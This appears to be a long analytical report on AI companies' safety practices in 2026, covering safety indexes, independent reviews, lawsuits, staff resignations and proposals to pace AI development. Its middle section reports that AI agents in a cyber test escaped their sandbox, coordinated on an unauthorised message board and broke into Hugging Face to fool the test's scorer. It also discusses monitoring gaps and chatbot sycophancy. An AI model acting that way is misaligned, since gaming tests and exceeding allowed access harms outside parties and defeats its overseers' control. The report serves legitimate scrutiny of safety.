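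Anthropic reached one of its most serious thresholds less than nine months after it withdrew its general promise to pause. Under its current policy, it has promised stronger security, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and outside review of its risk reports. Its promise to delay applies only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or they all have strong safeguards.

### Who controls the evidence

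Anthropic gave METR a lot of access between August and the end of October, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with researchers, though METR didn't ask to try the models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

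Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up AI research would also show others how to do it, and people worried about the pace of AI have reason to want it kept private. But the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's word for the result "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

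The terms had been worse a few weeks earlier, when Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic didn't block the review or redact any of it, but a reviewer who knows that the company can block a report may write a more cautious one. The three reviewers, all from METR, say they changed none of their conclusions during that process and expect different terms in future.

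### The AI Safety Index

METR spent months on one question at one company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, grades the whole industry twice a year. For its Summer 2026 index, published in July, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence collected up to June 3. The Future of Life Institute published these grades:

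| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
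| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower overall grade this time and only Meta got a higher one.

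Existential safety, the weakest domain, concerns whether a company has a credible plan for keeping very advanced AI under control. The institute writes that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but makes the results sound better than they are, because the best grade in its table is a D+. Six of the nine companies failed.

### How scope changes the ranking

Meta ranks fourth overall, well ahead of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba. But on current harms, the damage AI is already doing, Meta got a D- and they each got a C-. Ranked on current harms alone, Meta would tie with DeepSeek for sixth.

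If all six domains counted equally, current harms would make up about 17% of the total score. By a rough estimate that converts the letter grades back into numbers, Alibaba would overtake Meta if current harms made up about 39% of the total, and Z.ai would overtake Meta at about 44%. Plenty of people would give current harms that much weight.

First place is much more stable. Anthropic leads in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI is slightly ahead, so almost any weighting of these six domains would leave Anthropic first.

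Employment doesn't appear in the index's key findings or its advice to individual companies, and the achievements it lists for Anthropic don't include the Economic Index. If the institute added job loss as a seventh domain and weighted all seven equally, first place would be unlikely to change, but the order of the companies below could easily change. OpenAI would need to beat Anthropic on job loss by about 2.3 points, such as a B+ against a D, to take first place overall. Google DeepMind would need to beat OpenAI by only about 1.6 points to take second.

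### How far to trust the grades

The index is the best available comparison of AI companies' safety practices, mainly because hardly anyone else attempts one. It has several problems.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its worries. This bias probably lowers all the grades more than it changes the companies' ranking. A panel of optimists might give Bs instead of Ds, but it would presumably still rank a company with a published framework above one without.

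Each reviewer also decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute publishes only the average of their grades. Readers can't tell whether all seven gave Anthropic a C+ or whether some gave it an A and others a D. Small gaps between companies mean nothing, because one reviewer could reverse them. Z.ai beat Alibaba by 0.01, and the two would have swapped places if a single reviewer had marked Alibaba one notch higher throughout.

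A bigger problem is that the index rewards companies for disclosing information. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, compared with four for existential safety, and the three leading companies all got their best grades for information sharing. The institute also sent each company a survey, and the four that didn't answer it (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) finished in the bottom four places. This is probably partly because careless companies don't bother with surveys, and partly because companies that don't answer get no credit for precautions they haven't disclosed.

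Openness is worth rewarding because outsiders can't check safeguards that companies don't disclose. But a company can publish an excellent description of safeguards that it later drops. The reviewers found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct, and that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. Yet much of what they had to grade was public policies and company disclosures. The evidence also predates July, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems.

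Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, which customers can download, adjust and add their own controls to. It argues that it is also dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The criticism of the index is partly fair, because an index built around what the developer controls will favour companies that keep control. But this doesn't fully explain Mistral's result, since Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models and did much better on current harms. A company that releases open models can also still publish a safety framework, as the institute advised Mistral to do.

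Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them had answered the survey, though there was almost no interest at first.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Four months after Anthropic came top of the index, Tegmark and David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement and published it on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Combs (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that critics complained the company had retreated on its promises about regulation.

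Signing the statement is consistent with the grades, because a company can get the highest grade, a C+, and still not be safe. The same reviewers gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety. The signers single out Anthropic because, in their view, it alone uses a reputation for safety to win investors, staff and political influence.

The signatories listed in Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, along with people who want AI built as fast as possible. The founders of PauseAI, who want development to stop, also signed. This breadth shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one camp, but it makes the statement harder to interpret, because people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all can hardly mean the same thing by "safe". Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's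 culture clash* (2026) describes a split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety contrasts Anthropic's safety branding with its attempt to build AI that improves itself. According to Constantin, the specific complaint is that Anthropic warns the public about such AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic's general defence is Amodei's "race to the top", in which a careful company improves its competitors' habits. Anthropic can fairly claim that this worked in 2023, when competitors copied its framework. By 2026 some of them, like Anthropic, were making their promises depend on one another's behaviour, and spreading that habit is less to Anthropic's credit.

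The signers also say that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken them, but it announced the change in a long public post in February, which listed what had failed and explained why the company would no longer promise to stop alone. People can still reject those reasons.

The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic says it has championed laws that would make frontier developers more transparent. Both could be true, since a company can support rules requiring it to publish its plans and still oppose rules that would let someone else reject those plans.

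## What do safety failures and staff accounts show?

Safety failures make it easier to judge how seriously a company takes safety. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test, and OpenAI didn't find out for about a week. Several American states have since sued OpenAI over safety, and some researchers at the leading AI companies have resigned or spoken out. But the companies have also slowed or stopped some of their work because of the risks.

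### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set included 198 problems that none of its models had solved, some of which may have no solution.

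Agents rarely gave up when they got stuck. They set up a message board OpenAI had not authorised, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also got into other companies' services and part of OpenAI's research network. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected anything else its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

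The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face the next day whether OpenAI's data was safe. After a security alert on July 19, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and it claimed responsibility on July 21.

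OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, study about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, though many news reports said they wanted to steal the answers. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems. But the agents expected the scorer to reject those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, and the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

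It is reassuring that the investigators rarely saw agents trying to deceive people, and that some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. But hundreds of agents still attacked a real company just to get a better test score, which is worrying.

### Precautions OpenAI had but didn't use

OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, and agents going online without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared system. Engineers repaired it, accidentally wiping the message board, and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the people in charge of the repair didn't realise what the agents had been doing.

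OpenAI also had software that scans agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. The company later calculated that its current version, which it improved after the attack, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The version it had in July might have done worse. In a later experiment, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls.

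These findings are the best evidence in the episode that OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. OpenAI had useful tools for detecting such behaviour and was already running them elsewhere, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't fully explain the attack. It had a reasonable excuse for removing ChatGPT's controls, because testers need to know what a model can do without them. But that doesn't justify leaving out monitoring, which can stop a dangerous test without changing what the test measures.

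The attack is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's overall effort. It happened during a test meant to help OpenAI decide which safeguards its models needed, and a company that never ran such tests would have avoided this accident. It also doesn't show that OpenAI is more careless than its competitors, since Anthropic and Meta both said within weeks that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

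The outside investigators couldn't settle the question either. OpenAI limited their study to the agents' behaviour from July 7 to 13, so they didn't assess the company's safeguards or response. They took no payment. Outsiders learn about OpenAI's mistakes mostly from the company itself, and Platformer describes the access OpenAI gave these investigators as voluntary.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it "should never have occurred". A later outside review found gaps in how the company monitored its internal agents. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly. It said in October that it now monitors every evaluation and reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error with rewards) for models at least as capable as Astra, which it released in September. Staff must stop any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that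 the alert is false. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents that stop when a task is impossible, because it found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

### Why counting incidents can mislead

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, or about one in every 47,000 runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Without this search, Anthropic could have truthfully said that it knew of no incidents. Anthropic says it began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and told its testing partner and the affected organisations on July 27. It told the public on July 30.

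Suppose two companies make AI accountants. The first has 20 serious incidents in a year, finds 18 and publishes 15. The second has 60, finds 10 and publishes 2. A customer who compared the published numbers would choose the second company, which had three times as many incidents. Outsiders can learn little about how safe a company is from the number of incidents it discloses unless they also know how hard it looked for them.

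A lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rare hint of how many safety failures the public may not hear about. California, which brought the suit, says OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of them publicly. News reports of the lawsuit don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and some may have been trivial.

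### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed the suit on November 16. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he blamed a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. Bonta's office says it got much less help. Its complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), claims that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Both accounts could be accurate,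 because a company may share far more with researchers whose questions it has agreed to in advance than with a prosecutor.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop allegedly unlawful practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of 10,000 misled customers, they would total $50 million. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

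So far these are allegations, written by lawyers trying to win a case. But a court case could force OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the warnings in May and June, which would be better evidence of its priorities than anything it has chosen to publish.

### Harm to users

A month earlier, on October 14, eight other states had filed separate lawsuits about ChatGPT: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They allege that ChatGPT can then reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to hurt themselves or others.

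OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter limits. It says no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The central accusation is plausible because a chatbot that flatters people may also keep them as customers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was excessively flattering. The company later admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI deserves credit for withdrawing the update quickly and explaining the mistake, but it had put users' approval ahead of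 its testers' doubts.

It is much harder to show how much harm ChatGPT causes. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. The figure shows how many people OpenAI could harm or help, so even a small flaw in its safeguards would matter.

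Some of these states also want courts to restrict AI that improves itself unless its developer can show it is aligned with human values. They therefore treat harm to a teenager and loss of control of AI as parts of one safety problem, much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. None of the claims in these reports is about job loss.

### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years training AI models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Huo (2026) reported on NPR. He also wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people admit this fear only in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that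 Coxon was right.

Coxon's finances count against the idea that he talked about danger to make AI products seem powerful, as sceptics suspect AI companies of doing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic two months before he could keep any of his shares in the company, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. He still held shares in OpenAI, which might have given him a reason to attack Anthropic, but he criticised both companies.

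Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about the future because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is good evidence that someone with inside knowledge thinks the race is too dangerous, but not that Anthropic has skipped a particular precaution.

People who resign are not a random sample of employees. If five people in a company of 5,000 leave over safety, the other 4,995 might all be content, or hundreds might share the worry but stay because they need the salary or think they can do more good inside. People who leave may also object to one company rather than to the whole industry. Zoë Hitzig publicly resigned from OpenAI earlier in 2026, as 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reports, and later joined Anthropic.

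Employees have reasons to keep quiet. Many own shares that could lose value if they criticised the company, and they usually sign confidentiality agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and threatened in its documents to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped these terms after the news site Vox revealed them. Those who speak out despite such pressures are probably more worried than the average employee, but other worried employees probably stay silent.

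The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge such cases from outside. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with them. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

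Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. A company that works with outside evaluators needs rules about what its staff may send them. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking up. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, a year with few complaints from OpenAI's staff could reflect reluctance to speak rather than a lack of concerns.

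In late November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

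The Axios report covers people who still work at the companies, so it doesn't rely only on those who left. But "many" could mean 30 people or 1,000, and readers can't check how Axios found them. An anonymous survey of all staff, run by an outsider, would be far more informative.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written something similar under his own name. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This deserves more weight than most criticism because he helps run one of the companies he is criticizing, and a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. He wanted voluntary slowdowns to become more common, but he did not announce one in the essay.

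### Models that companies held back

OpenAI had already slowed down once, over its then-unreleased model Astra. On August 7, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). "Critical" means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

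OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

The company said this had come at "great cost" but gave no total. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing for the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI expects its new safeguards to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. If they applied to all of a $100 million training run, it would cost $120 million. The safeguards are better evidence of a lasting commitment than the pause, because OpenAI has to pay for them every time it trains a model under the new rules.

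OpenAI did slow down, but fairly briefly. By September 9, a month after OpenAI announced the slowdown, Fortune (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had released. OpenAI had also begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. That didn't necessarily break the pause, which covered reinforcement learning, usually a later stage of training.

Anthropic paused some training and cybersecurity tests after its own incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). But in mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic sells its newest model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations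 working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for the other version, Mythos 5.2. Restricting access presumably costs Anthropic some sales, but it hasn't said how many.

A company can also benefit from announcing that its product is dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 now looks weak. OpenAI may have been sincere, and caution about new technology sometimes proves unnecessary. But a delay is more convincing evidence of concern for safety when it causes the company to lose money or a lead over its competitors.

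Withholding a model from customers doesn't prevent it from doing harm while the company uses or tests it. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. In November, Axios reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

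## How much safety work would be enough?

A company can take safety seriously and still do too little, because it keeps the profit from moving fast and bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Suppose two AI companies would each make $10 billion over the next two years if both did thorough safety work. Either could save $1 billion by cutting that work. If only one did, it would also release its product first and take $3 billion of profit from its rival. But each cut adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company $100 billion and everyone else $900 billion. On average, a single cut costs each company $2 billion in disaster losses.

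| | Company B is careful | Company B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | Both make $10 billion | A makes $5 billion, B makes $12 billion |
| **Company A cuts safety** | A makes $12 billion, B makes $5 billion | Both make $7 billion |

Each company makes $2 billion more by cutting safety work, whatever its rival does. So both cut, and each makes $7 billion instead of the $10 billion it would have made if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two cuts also cost everyone else $36 billion on average, which doesn't appear in the companies' accounts.

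In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a similar race between three companies. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race towards AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. In his main scenario they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. By his averaged estimate, about 65% of that gap comes from the contest to win customers, and the rest from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

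Gan assumed a fast race by setting the reward for being first so that companies would put half their compute into better models. His rule for all companies is extreme, since it leaves only 0.06% of compute for improving models. His more useful result is that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety that a rule for everyone would bring.

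### What would make care pay?

Liability could change the result. Cutting safety gains each company $2 billion, and a 2% chance of owing $100 billion is an expected loss of the same size. The cut would therefore stop being profitable if courts could make a company pay more than $100 billion for a disaster its cut had caused. Mills reports that President Trump and others point to liability as a reason to expect safe AI. But in the example, the disaster has already cost the company $100 billion, which may be everything it had, and a court can't collect from a bankrupt company. After a bad enough catastrophe, there might be no court. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, because an insurer charges for the risk in advance.

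A regulator could instead fine companies for cutting safety, whether or not a disaster follows. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion if inspectors caught every cut, or $4 billion if they caught half. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which would do little to deter a company in this position.

Customers could also make safety profitable. If enough of them preferred the more careful company, a company that cut safety work might take less than $1 billion from its rival, too little to make the cut worthwhile. Customers already reward companies for avoiding faults they notice. An office will pay more for an AI accountant that doesn't invent receipts, but it has little reason to pay more for one whose maker is less likely to cause a disaster that harms strangers.

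### Does the race to the top work?

Amodei's "race to the top" is an attempt to change these payoffs without waiting for a government to act. According to his November essay, Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its responsible practices attract talented staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of those practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people do this, he writes, those companies become more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

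This is plausible, because a few hundred researchers can be worth more to an AI company than a fine would cost it. But the evidence about recruits is Amodei's account. In the public record, companies have copied the practices that required them to give up the least. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, but the promise to stop if a model proved too dangerous didn't last at any of the three. Wanting a reputation for care seems to be enough to get companies to test models and publish reports, but not to make them give up a lead.

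Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies and 75% with three, because each has one more rival to beat. On those numbers, a careful newcomer would have to improve the others' behaviour a great deal just to make up for joining. However, Gan treats all the companies as equally careful, which Anthropic denies. Anthropic's founding bet, according to a company statement quoted by Lawfare, was that powerful AI might be coming regardless, so it was better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. If another company would have taken its place, Anthropic didn't add a competitor, but there is no way to test whether that would have happened.

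### From racing to pacing

By September 2026, AI's growing role in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced Amodei that setting a good example was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warns that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

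His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check the other's compliance.

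The idea had support inside the companies before Amodei wrote about it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter that summer asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development.

On November 30, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, gives the details:

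- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, not just before release.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders inside each company would check that its safety practices work as described.
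- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a significantly better model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** An agency would block models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on research compute because it rewards companies for making models safer.

Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days.

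Amodei thinks a wait of at least 60 days would be right if every company had to wait, but his own company is willing to wait only 14 days while its rivals don't have to. That gap is good evidence that competition affects how much safety work a company does. Still, waiting the extra six weeks would be a real sacrifice, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

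### What critics of pacing say

Some critics think the plan is too weak. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) notes Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Others accept the need for rules but don't want the companies to write them. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race.

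Trump wrote that he wouldn't slow AI down and that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei's September proposal, though the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft welcomed it within hours. By December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

Many people suspect that pacing protects whoever is ahead. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says the word "frontier" works like a moat. The worry is fair for licences and inspections, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. It is less convincing for capability thresholds, because the leader reaches them first and has to stop while its rivals catch up.

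In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that they didn't specify a waiting period, a role for government or a means of enforcement. In the two-company example, an agreement like that changes nothing, because each company still makes $2 billion more by breaking it.

### A fixed share

A government that could enforce a rule would still need to decide how much safety work to require. The simplest answer is a fixed share of research budgets. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In a revised version published in *Science* in May 2024, they estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

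No frontier company appears to have adopted the one-third target, and neither the White House accord nor Amodei's five principles includes a minimum share. The AI Futures Project has proposed a related idea, minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. Anthropic's 6% is far below a third, but it is a share of research compute rather than of a research budget, and the target's "safety and ethical use" covers much more than Anthropic counted.

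A fixed share costs rivals about the same proportion of their budgets, so no company loses its place by complying, and nobody has to agree on the chance of catastrophe first. But a third is a round number, not a calculated one. It would be far too much if AI posed almost no danger and could be far too little if the danger were severe. A fixed share also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. When Gan raises every racing company's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the companies take compute from customers and increase their capabilities research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%, but the faster race offsets part of the benefit.

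### Weighing costs and benefits

One way to estimate how much safety work the risk justifies is to start with what people pay to avoid other dangers. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This means, for example, that 10,000 people would each pay about $1,000 to prevent one death among them, not that anyone would accept $10 million to die.

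In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this to AI. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, avoiding that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the $100,000 could justify spending 5% to 10% of income each year, if the spending removed the whole risk.

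Of course, the money might not do that. Jones's main case assumes that people can remove only half of the risk, however much they spend, and that an entire year's GDP would remove half of that part. With these assumptions, his model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, share of GDP a year |
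|---|---|
| None (1% risk) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

These percentages don't fit Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to count one year of lost income but the safety that ten years of spending would buy. If it counted all ten years of cost, the same assumptions would justify spending 15.8% of GDP only for a risk of about 10%, and no spending for a risk below roughly 2.4%.

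So Jones's case for heavy spending depends on a higher risk than the 1% he starts from. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. At 5%, the corrected calculation still supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. Even before any correction, the best choice in a third of his 10 million simulations was to spend nothing, mainly because the risk was low and the money bought little safety.

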